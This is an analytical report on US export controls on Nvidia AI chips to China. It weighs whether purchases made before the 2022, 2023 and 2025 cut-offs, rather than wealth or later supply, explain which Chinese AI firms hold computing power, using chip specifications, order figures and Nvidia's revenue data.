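# Buying Nvidia Chips Before US Export Controls: How Far It Explains Which Chinese AI Firms Have Computing Power

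## The chips, the cut-off dates and what buying ahead means

Since August 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, mainly Nvidia's, to China, and it has tightened the rules several times. Each tightening stops new shipments, but chips already in China keep running. A Chinese firm that took delivery before a cut-off date has chips that its competitors can no longer simply order from Nvidia. Does the date of purchase decide which Chinese firms have compute, the computing capacity to train and run AI models, or would the same firms have come out ahead anyway because they had more money, better access to suppliers, or other ways of getting chips later?

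### Why AI firms need these chips

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running it mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers together. Ordinary processors are poor at this. A graphics processing unit (GPU), originally built to draw images, does thousands of such multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs as the de facto standard for AI, with Nvidia's by far the most widely used.

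Firms need the chips for training, which builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights against huge amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer users. The two jobs strain different parts of a chip. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, the weights of a model with 70 billion of them fill 140 gigabytes of memory. Training that model needs about 560 gigabytes, because the machine must also hold the corrections it is computing and a running record of earlier ones. Nvidia's leading data-centre chips of 2020 and 2022, the A100 and H100, have 80 gigabytes each, so just holding the model in memory during training takes seven chips, and finishing in reasonable time takes many more. The chips must keep exchanging results, so slow links between them hurt training.

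Inference speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads every weight while doing only about one operation per byte. An A100 could do more than 150 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time, and the 70-billion-weight model produces roughly 14 tokens a second. Operators reduce the problem by answering many users together, so that each read of the weights produces a token for every user.

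### Five chips

Nvidia designed three chips for China to comply with US export rules. The A800 and H800 replaced the A100 and H100 there after 2022, and the H20 followed in 2024.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed, both directions (gigabytes per second) | TPP | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 600 | 4,992 | August 26, 2022 |
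| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 | 15,824 | August 26, 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 2.0 | under 600 | 4,992 | October 23, 2023 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | under 600 | 15,824 | October 23, 2023 |
| H20 | about 148 | above 3.35 | no legal cap | about 2,370 | April 9, 2025 |

The speeds for the A100 and H100 come from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same arithmetic and memory figures, apart from rounding. The A800 and H800 rows rely on Del Sozzo and colleagues' finding that these chips use basically the same silicon as the A100 and H100. Nvidia reduced the link speed on both and, on the H800, the speed of 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. All rows describe the modules that go into multi-chip servers. Nvidia also sold the H800 as a plug-in card with slower memory (2,039 gigabytes per second, according to *Benchmarking and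 Dissecting the Nvidia Hopper GPU Architecture*, 2024), so published H800 figures sometimes differ.

The table gives only the 2022 rule's limit for the link speeds of the A800 and H800. News coverage has put the A800's link speed at 300 gigabytes per second, but that number is suspect. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) gives the A100's speed as exactly 300 in each direction and 600 in total, so someone may have mistaken a one-way speed for a two-way one.

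### TPP and the H100-equivalent

TPP, total processing performance, is the measure by which US rules decide whether a chip is too fast to export freely. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the calculation multiplies by 2. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 494.5 trillion steps, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The threshold has been 4,800 since 2022, and the A100, at 4,992, exceeds it by 4%. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes the speed gained by skipping zeros, which doubles many advertised figures.

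The H20's entry takes one more step. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's fastest chip has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with better memory but the same arithmetic speed, so dividing 3.54 by 23.6 gives the H20's TPP as 15% of the H100's.

Chinese firms own mixtures of all these chips, which can be added up in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. An A800 counts as 0.32 of an H100 (312 ÷ 989) and an H20 as 0.15. A firm with 10,000 of each would have about 4,700 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of them from the A800s.

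This is badly misleading as a guide to inference. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than even the H100, and memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can write answers. In the one-user calculation above, an A800 generates about 14 tokens a second per chip and an H20 at least 24. The unit values the H20 at half an A800, even though the H20 is at least two-thirds faster at this job. That advantage shrinks as an operator serves more users at once, because the chips then have more arithmetic to do. The unit overstates the value of the A800 and H800, at least for training, because it doesn't account for their slower links.

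### The cut-off dates

The 2022 cut-off began on August 26, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the "forthcoming" H100 to China, including Hong Kong. Nvidia disclosed the restriction on August 31, five days after it took effect, according to filings quoted by the hardware news site Tom's Hardware in *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). Licences were still possible, but Nvidia had no assurance that the government would grant any, Fortune (2022) reported. Because the H100 had not yet reached the market, any stock bought before August 2022 consists of A100s, which had been on sale for two years, or older chips.

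Within days of the letter, the government authorised Nvidia to keep using its Hong Kong facility for "order fulfillment and logistics" of A100s and H100s until September 1, 2023. Nvidia still could not sell either chip to a customer in China without a licence, as Tom's Hardware explained, so Chinese buyers did not gain an extra year. Nvidia ran much of its worldwide distribution from warehouses in Hong Kong, and the authorisation let them keep operating. Two related permissions let Nvidia finish developing the H100 and, until March 2023, support American customers who already had A100s.

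On October 7, 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, issued a general rule in place of the private letter. The rule covered only chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a total link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia slowed the links and went on selling. A firm that had missed the A100 could soon buy the A800, with the same arithmetic speed, or the H800, with three times the speed. For about a year, latecomers could legally buy a better chip than the one early buyers had stocked, which makes buying before the first cut-off a weaker explanation for which firms have computing power.

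The rule of October 17, 2023 closed that gap by dropping the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the rule also covered any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a firm not itself under US sanctions could still rent chips in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set November 17 as the effective date, giving exporters a one-month grace period.

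The month's notice was cut to six days on October 23, when the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2023) notes that the US typically gives companies a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered and sometimes paid for. Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the original deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2023). TechNode (2023) named Tencent and ByteDance among the customers now cut off.

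Companies complained that the October 2022 rule gave them too little time to adjust. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese users buy chip-making equipment and stockpile parts for future supercomputers. That answer was not specifically about Nvidia's GPUs, but the reasoning applies to them too.

Although the grace period was short, Nvidia had warned investors in a quarterly report in May 2023 that the US government might restrict the A800 and H800 at any time. Anyone in China who read the report had five months to act.

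Nvidia made the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its TPP of about 2,370 was far below the threshold of 4,800, so the government needed a different criterion to restrict it. On April 9, 2025 the government told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence, with no grace period. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. On April 14 the government added that the requirement would apply indefinitely, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing. In the days before that disclosure, the press had reported that the Trump administration had decided against new curbs on the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, according to Data Center Dynamics.

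The three cut-offs gave buyers a total of six days' public notice. Almost nobody can order, pay for and receive thousands of servers in that time. The chips Chinese firms held on each date came from earlier purchases, made either in the ordinary course of business or because the firms had guessed that controls were coming.

A cut-off is not always final. In December 2025 the US agreed to let approved customers in China buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a 25% fee on the sales.

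### Orders, deliveries, installed chips and stockpiles

Reports about Chinese chip buying often treat four different things as one, and the differences are large enough to change the answer.

Export rules apply on the day a chip ships, so a contract signed before the cut-off doesn't help a buyer whose chips are still in a warehouse outside China. In the quarter when the H20 was restricted, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of the chips before the notice arrived and was left with another $2.5 billion that it could not ship (Nvidia, 2025). A count of Chinese firms' orders would have included both amounts. Nvidia's waiting times have at times exceeded twelve months, so a firm that places a rush order (one brought forward because the buyer expects a ban) when the first rumours appear may well be too late.

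A delivery is better evidence, but it is hard to trace. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, who resell them, and it assigns revenue to countries by billing address. Its China figures may therefore include chips that a distributor still holds and leave out chips that a Chinese company will use in another country.

A delivered chip does no computing until its owner has installed it in a server, connected it to the others and secured the electricity to run it. A firm with GPUs in storage has an early stock that may be useful later, but it has no more compute yet.

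A stockpile in the strict sense, meaning chips that a firm bought because it expected a ban, is the hardest of the four to establish. A company that bought A100s in 2021 for its ordinary business had an early stock on August 26, 2022, without having planned one. From outside, it looks the same as a company that had expected the letter. Telling them apart takes evidence of motive, such as a statement by an executive or a jump in orders that the firm's usual growth cannot explain. "Early stock" here therefore means any chips that a firm received before the cut-off that applied to them, whatever its reason for buying them. Chips from a rush order count only if they arrived in time.

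## Three explanations of why some Chinese firms have more chips

Interest in the chips that Chinese firms bought before the controls grew largely out of the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory. In January 2025 it released R1, a model roughly on par with one OpenAI had released four months earlier, and analysts in Washington wanted to know where it had got the computing power. Several said that DeepSeek had bought its chips while the rules still allowed it.

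Those analysts were arguing about whether export controls hold China back against the United States. A further claim is that early purchases also explain why some Chinese firms have more chips than others. There are two competing explanations. One is that the richest firms would have led anyway, and the other is that later supply soon far exceeds whatever firms bought early.

### Early buying

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the fullest case in March 2025, in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He put DeepSeek's success down largely to the delayed effect of the October 2022 rule, which left the A800 and H800 on sale for a year. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), likewise blamed slow updates to the rules for letting Chinese firms stockpile. Applied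 to competition among Chinese firms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Chips already in China keep working. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, pointed out in January 2025 that China was still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions.
2. What a latecomer can buy instead is worse. The H20 is far slower than the H100 at arithmetic. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, improved on its first Ascend 910 by a factor of only 1.2 with the 910B, according to RAND, while the industry's leaders were tripling performance with each generation. In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, concluded that Huawei would not close the gap with Nvidia this decade.
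3. New supply of the best chips is closed, and money does not open it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us". The problem, he said, was the ban on shipping advanced chips.
4. Since everyone keeps what they have and nobody can add much, the distribution of chips on the day of the cut-off persists.
5. The holders can train models and earn money that latecomers cannot. More compute allows more experiments, most of which fail, and a widely used model generates data for training the next one. Firms without enough chips have to turn customers away: Fortune (2024) reported that the start-up Moonshot AI was warning users of its chatbot about insufficient computing power at peak hours.

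DeepSeek's parent company is the best single case for this view. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. According to CSIS, only four other companies in China had as many, all of them major technology firms. High-Flyer then bought H800s before the October 2023 cut-off. NSDPI's *Deepseek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) lists the quantity as unknown. Sheehan and Winter-Levy stress in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025) that DeepSeek acquired most of its training chips while selling them to China was still legal. Lin and Heim suggest that DeepSeek's famous efficiency may have come from having so many chips early on, because finding a way to train with fewer chips takes many trial runs.

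A firm that stocked up on chips early can still run short, though. Fortune reported that the video platform Kuaishou had trained its video-generation model, Kling, on Nvidia chips such as the A800 but still had to limit how many people could try the test version.

The argument's own supporters also give it a time limit. Heim and Huang say the real test will come when old data centres need upgrading or expansion. *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the similar point that stockpiled GPUs age and need replacing. Both were predicting that the United States would pull away from China, but if they are right, the firms that bought early will also lose their advantage over other Chinese firms as their chips wear out or become outdated. How long that will take is still disputed.

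### Money and scale

Suppose every cut-off had fallen a year earlier or a year later. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would probably still have more chips than a start-up with one product. People who follow the finances of Chinese technology firms tend to explain the distribution of chips this way, often without discussing export rules at all. Their case, put in order:

1. Computing power costs more than most AI firms can pay. ByteDance budgeted nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for AI in 2026, more than half of it for chips, according to Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China's AI Race* (2026). Most start-ups, meanwhile, were giving up consumer apps for products aimed at particular industries because of prohibitive costs, as Caixin's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reported.
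2. The leaders' money comes from businesses that owe nothing to an early stock of chips. Analysts at Zheshang Securities estimated ByteDance's capital spending in 2024 at 80 billion yuan, nearly as much as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent spent together, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. Tech Edition, summarising the same research, adds that cash from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, helped pay for it.
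3. A rich firm buys whenever a legal chip is on sale. Chinese firms including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, the South China Morning Post reported.
4. A rich firm that misses a chip can buy it from someone who didn't. The same newspaper relayed a report in the Chinese magazine Caijing that Tencent and Alibaba had bought Nvidia chips out of ByteDance's stockpile, worth roughly 100 billion yuan.
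5. The same firms would therefore lead whatever the dates of the rules, and an early stock is a symptom of wealth.

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who founded the start-up 01.AI, is the best-known person to hold a view like this. Mo and Wu reported for Reuters that he has called it "courageous" for a start-up to invest in its own models against well-funded giants. His own firm has stopped training the largest models. He expected the Chinese market to consolidate around DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, according to TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025).

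DeepSeek's place on that list is awkward for the money explanation, because DeepSeek is not a giant. A defender of that explanation can reply that it was never poor either. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had spent more than 1.2 billion yuan, about $180 million at the time, on two data centres. On this view, Liang could say that money was not the problem because he already had enough of it, while a lack of money stops most of his competitors. Allen interprets the remark differently.

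By 2026 Liang's position had changed. The largest AI models had about 800 billion active parameters (the weights a model uses for each token), roughly ten times as many as China's most advanced models. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing power, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

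Wealth alone isn't enough. Zhou Chang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, left for ByteDance in August 2024 and cited a lack of computing resources, according to Caixin. Alibaba wasn't short of cash, but it may have chosen to spend less on chips than ByteDance did, in which case the right measure would be willingness to spend rather than wealth. More recently, Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). On the day it published that figure, Alibaba warned that new US rules could still affect its plans for data centres abroad.

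In most cases, the effects of money and early buying are hard to tell apart because the same firms had both. Benjamin Ho, an equity strategist at Maybank, expects fierce competition for computing power inside China after the US restrictions of November 2026. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed "thanks to early investments in domestic data centres and hardware". Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that some start-ups already rent capacity from Alibaba and ByteDance while also building their own data centres. Ho's judgement fits either explanation, since the firms he names invested early and are also very rich. We can separate the two explanations by looking at a rich firm that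 bought late and a poorer one that bought early.

### Later supply

Both explanations so far assume that it matters a good deal who held which chips on a given day. Researchers who count chips by source have reason to doubt that:

1. Each cut-off closes one product, and Nvidia soon has another. US officials had expected a new chip for China to take years, according to CSIS. They did not realise that Nvidia could alter a finished chip by blowing tiny fuses on it, a feature meant for working around manufacturing defects. Nvidia turned A100s into A800s that way. After the 2023 cut-off came the H20, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates of about one million Nvidia GPUs legally delivered to China in 2024.
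2. The replacement is good enough, even for training. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, showed from Tencent's published documentation that the company had trained Hunyuan-Large, then the largest open model of its kind, on H20s.
3. A firm can use chips that it doesn't own and that never enter China. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms.
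4. Chinese chips fill more of the gap each year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia within a year as the leading source of computing power in China, at least by rated speed.
5. Since the total keeps growing, any fixed stock shrinks as a share of it, so buying early gives a firm an advantage of months and not years. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has multiplied by 2.5 each year, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. At that rate a cluster that matches the world's best today has 40% of the leader's speed after one year and 16% after two.

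The strongest numbers come from Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* for ChinaTalk, which adds up every source he could find and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. By his figures, all the A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese buyers obtained legally account for about 217,000 of these, less than 8%. Chinese-made chips account for 904,000 and overseas capacity for about a million. Smuggled chips make up much of the rest, though nobody knows precisely how many there are.

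The H20s, about 224,000 H100-equivalents in Zakaria's count, can be classed as either early stock or later supply. They were later supply for a firm that had missed the chance to buy H800s, but early stock relative to the April 2025 cut-off. Adding them to the older chips roughly doubles the early stock, to about 16% of the total.

Yicai Global reported that in 2026 DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the preceding two months. If so, China's best-known early buyer got most of its computing power from recent deliveries.

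In defence of the early-buying explanation, share of total compute is a poor measure of what an early stock of chips is worth. Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino estimated China's computing power from the demand side in a companion ChinaTalk article and reached almost the same total, but he warned that the chips are not interchangeable. Weaker chips can serve users, while training needs the best, such as H800s. Corvino estimated that about 128,000 H100-equivalents were dedicated to training. Zakaria counted 217,000 in A100s, A800s and H800s, so these older chips could in principle have covered all of China's large training runs despite being a small part of the total. Both figures are rough, and Corvino's depends on guesses about how many hours a year training clusters run.

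It is less clear how much overseas capacity helps with training. Zakaria doubted that it suits large runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba do train models abroad, and that DeepSeek is the exception, having stockpiled chips and kept training in China. Firms can also train on Chinese chips, though this "usually takes more time and more engineering", according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*.

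This argument depends on later supply staying open. Since November 19, 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a US licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Chinese chips cannot quickly make up the difference. SMIC, the country's top chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips, as Kok and colleagues report. These limits make chips already installed in China more valuable, regardless of when their owners bought them.

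### Four tests

The three explanations lead to different expectations on four points.

| Test | Early buying | Money and scale | Later supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did suppliers deliver the rush orders before the cut-off? | Yes, for the most part; otherwise there is no advantage to keep | Mostly to the biggest customers, who could absorb a missed delivery | It hardly matters, because buyers replace the missing chips within months |
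| Who came late? | Firms that expanded into AI after the cut-off, rich or poor, and they stay behind | Firms short of money; a rich latecomer catches up | Firms of every kind, and they catch up once new supply opens |
| Did the ranking of firms by compute stay fixed? | Yes, as it stood at the cut-off | Yes, unless budgets change | No; it moves towards firms with the best access to new supply |
| Did early holders make better models? | Yes, for years | Only the rich ones | At most for a short time |

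Delivery is the easiest point to check and the one that could most weaken the early-buying explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had more than 1.3 million H20s on order in 2025, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. If few of those chips reached China before April 9, those orders cannot have given any firm a lasting lead.

The best way to separate the effects of money and timing is to look at wealthy firms that missed a cut-off. If such a firm remained short of chips for years, the shortage would be hard to explain by its budget alone. If it caught up within a few months, its chip supply would be equally hard to explain by timing.

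A fixed ranking of firms would count against later supply as the main explanation, but it would not help choose between the other two. The ranking is also hard to observe, because national totals like Zakaria's don't show how many chips each firm holds, and Epoch AI groups all Chinese customers together. Later supply could far exceed the early stock without changing the order of firms, for example if ByteDance bought most of the A100s and then most of the chips that followed.

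Model quality is the weakest test, because good engineering can make up for missing chips. Moonshot and MiniMax have produced world-class models with limited computing power, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Some Chinese laboratories have also saved computing power by training their models on the outputs of American ones. A strong model from a firm that bought chips early is therefore only modest evidence that those chips were the reason for its success. The evidence would be stronger if firms with similar budgets and equally good engineers, but without the chips, had tried to build such a model and failed.

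## What was bought before the 2022 and 2023 cut-offs

Chinese firms had almost no chance to buy ahead of the first cut-off, because the US government's letter of August 26, 2022 was already in force when they learned of it. Fortune reported Nvidia's warning that it could lose up to $400 million of sales to Chinese customers that quarter.

Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* attributes to China 19% of the company's $15.0 billion of data-centre revenue in the year to January 2023, or an average of about $710 million a quarter. The letter therefore put a little over half of an average quarter's sales there at risk. A rush to buy would probably have left many more unfilled orders, as one did a year later.

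The $400 million excludes any orders for later quarters, so it isn't conclusive on its own. But in November 2022 Nvidia told investors that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the lost revenue, and that Chinese demand more broadly "remains soft", according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q3 2023 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. Soft demand could also mean that buyers had already stocked up, but then they would have had little reason to still have hundreds of millions of dollars of orders open in August.

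### Who held A100s in August 2022

Most firms with A100s had bought them for ordinary business. Chatbots were not yet a reason to buy, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until three months after the letter. Baidu was developing self-driving taxis with Nvidia hardware, according to a 2022 article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. High-Flyer, which had more than 10,000 A100s, was a trading firm.

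Figures for other firms are scarce and do not agree well. The best source is a Financial Times story of August 2023, which Today in the Markets reposted as *China's internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions*. Two employees told the newspaper that ByteDance had stockpiled at least 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. That number dates from a year after the first cut-off, though people often cite it as if it described ByteDance's holding at the time. By August 2023 ByteDance was offering cloud customers A800s as well as A100s, and its holding in August 2022 may have been smaller.

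Employees at several companies also told the Financial Times that in early 2023 most Chinese internet giants had fewer than a few thousand chips suitable for training large language models. This seems to conflict with the CSIS claim that four big technology firms each had as many A100s as High-Flyer in mid-2022. The employees may have counted only chips that were free for new work, excluding those already used to recommend videos or serve cloud customers, or one of the two accounts may be wrong.

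If the employees are right, most of the giants had stocked very few chips before the first cut-off. Three thousand A100s are about 950 H100-equivalents. A year later, four of these companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023, an average of 25,000 each.

### How the A800 softened the first cut-off

Nvidia had a strong reason to find a replacement product quickly, since China had supplied 26% of its revenue in its 2022 financial year (TechNode, 2022). Within days of the letter, the company told PC Gamer that it was working to meet its Chinese customers' planned purchases with other products (*US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*).

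The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022. In a story carried by The Express Tribune, Reuters reported that by early November at least two major Chinese server makers were offering the chip on their websites, one of them in a product previously advertised with the A100. The story also cites a Chinese distributor's specification, which lists chip-to-chip links of 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100. Deliveries may have taken longer. Li, writing for the Chinese trade site ijiwei, cited a Digitimes Asia forecast that customers would wait a few more months.

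Since only the A800's links were slower than the A100's, only the time chips spend waiting for each other's results increased. If a cluster of A100s spends 10% of a 100-day training run waiting, cutting the link speed by a third makes each transfer take 50% longer, so the 10 days become 15 and the run takes 105 days. If the cluster spends 30% of the run waiting, the run takes 115 days. A firm could make up for either delay by buying somewhat more chips. A Chinese company that missed the A100 therefore faced a few months of waiting and a modest loss of speed, provided it could pay for A800s.

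The much faster H800 followed quickly. The Financial Times reported that Tencent's cloud division was renting out clusters of H800s by April 2023, eight months after the letter. Even a firm that owned no chips could therefore use them.

### The $5 billion order

The firms had more reason to buy chips quickly before the second cut-off than before the first. ChatGPT had set off a race to build large language models, and Nvidia had warned in May 2023 that Washington might restrict the A800 and H800.

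In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s to be delivered in 2023, and $4 billion was for GPUs to be delivered in 2024. The 2024 deliveries included almost 70,000 A800s for ByteDance, worth about $700 million. Both batches of A800s work out at about $10,000 a chip.

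The newspaper called this a buying frenzy driven by fear of new export controls. It also mentioned a worldwide shortage of GPUs, which would have made companies order early even without new controls. Nvidia replied, in Yicai Global's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, that internet and cloud firms spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead. Nvidia had an interest in playing down the idea that its customers were rushing to buy before new controls, but large orders for the following year are normal in this industry.

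The weeks just before the October rule offer better evidence of a race to buy. Some Chinese companies talked to Nvidia about buying more L40S chips because the industry expected a ban on the A800 and H800, according to a late October 2023 Wall Street Journal report, which World Trade Scanner carries under the title *Nvidia's $5 Billion of China Orders in Limbo After Latest U.S. Curbs*. The L40S was a poor substitute because it is better suited to running models than to training them, so wanting more of it makes most sense as a hedge. The hedge failed because the rule also covered the L40S.

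The 2023 orders had already been delivered, but major Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu, had more than $5 billion of orders outstanding for 2024, according to the same report. That is at least $1 billion more than the Financial Times had reported in August. The firms may have ordered more after that report, or the two newspapers may have counted different buyers.

The letter of October 23 ended the grace period, so Nvidia had to drop its plan to ship some of these orders early and turned to supplying customers in the United States and elsewhere. Nvidia said in its annual report for the year to January 28, 2024 that it had received no licences to ship the restricted chips to China.

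Delivery dates depended partly on Nvidia's production schedule, so a Chinese firm that ordered early would not necessarily receive its chips early. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Nvidia had not prioritized making A800s and H800s in 2023 and planned to sell more of them in 2024.

Ordering early also cost little, because customers can generally cancel, change or delay their purchases with little notice and without penalty, according to Nvidia's annual report. A company that feared a ban could therefore order more chips than it needed and cancel the excess later. Some of the $5 billion may have been for these extra chips, in which case the firms lost fewer chips than that figure suggests.

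### How much arrived

If only the 2023 part of the order reported by the Financial Times reached China, the four firms received $1 billion of the $5 billion in chips, or about 100,000 A800s, equivalent to some 32,000 H100s. At the same price, the other $4 billion would have bought 400,000 more A800s, equivalent to about 126,000 H100s, though the real number was probably lower if some of the money was for the more expensive H800.

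These numbers suggest the rush mostly failed, but the reported order was only part of what Chinese customers bought. Nvidia's accounts show much larger total revenue from China, including Hong Kong, which rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $10.3 billion in the year to January 2024. That total covers everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for gamers, so data-centre revenue is a better measure.

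Nvidia publishes China's share of its data-centre revenue for each year. For the final quarter of fiscal 2024, when the new rule was in force, it describes that share as a "mid-single digit percentage". Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* gives total data-centre revenue for that quarter, so China's revenue can be estimated for the quarter and, by subtraction, for the earlier part of the year.

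| Period | Data-centre revenue, worldwide | China's share | Data-centre revenue, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | 19% | $2.9 billion |
| Year to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | 14% | $6.7 billion |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | $18.4 billion | about 5% | about $0.9 billion |
| February to October 2023 | $29.1 billion | about 20% | about $5.7 billion |

The last row is the year's total minus the final quarter. Nvidia's third quarter ended on October 29, 2023, six days after the letter, so the row covers almost exactly the part of the year in which the A800 and H800 could legally be sold to China. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from $5.3 billion to $6.2 billion.

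Nvidia's November 2023 earnings call supports the estimate. The chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that sales of the newly restricted products to China and the other affected countries had consistently made up 20% to 25% of data-centre revenue, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. The other countries, which include Vietnam and parts of the Middle East, would account for the difference between this share and the estimate.

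Chinese customers paid Nvidia $5.7 billion before the 2023 cut-off, more than five times the $1 billion in the Financial Times story. Several things can explain the gap. The $1 billion covered only A800s, while Tencent and Alibaba were also receiving H800s. It also covered only four companies, and there were many other buyers, including High-Flyer. Data-centre revenue also includes networking equipment and less powerful chips, so dividing $5.7 billion by $10,000 per chip would not give the number of A800s sold.

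Nvidia assigns revenue by billing address, so the China figure could also be too high or too low. Customers billed in Taiwan, home to many server makers, accounted for $13.4 billion of revenue in the same year, and some of their servers may have gone to Chinese firms.

Chinese customers bought $5.7 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products before the cut-off, and a further $5 billion of orders never arrived, so roughly half of China's total demand was met. This comparison is looser than the first, because the sales figure covers all Chinese customers and the cancelled orders came only from major ones. The first calculation covered only the order that alarmed the press, of which perhaps a fifth was delivered.

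Sales were also growing so fast that moving the cut-off by a few months would have made a great difference. Half of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue between February and October 2023 came in the last three months. If China's share was steady, as Kress's remark suggests, Chinese customers received nearly $3 billion of equipment between August and October. A July cut-off would have blocked about half of their purchases that year, and delaying it until the following spring would have let through a good part of the 2024 orders.

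China's spending on Nvidia's data-centre products roughly doubled in a year, but the rest of the world's grew about as quickly. China's share of those sales therefore held steady, at 19% in the year before and about 20% in the nine months before the cut-off. If Chinese firms had been stockpiling on top of their ordinary needs, and Nvidia had supplied them, their share should have risen. Order books suggest that they wanted more, but Nvidia was short of chips, and its revenue reflects only what it chose to ship.

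The effect of the missing chips is less certain. Bernstein Research estimated soon after the rule that training on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, would cost 30% more because it takes more chips and electricity. A company like ByteDance could tolerate that increase. But the estimate covers only cost, and reflects little of the difficulty of making many more old chips work together on one model.

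### What Tencent and Baidu told investors

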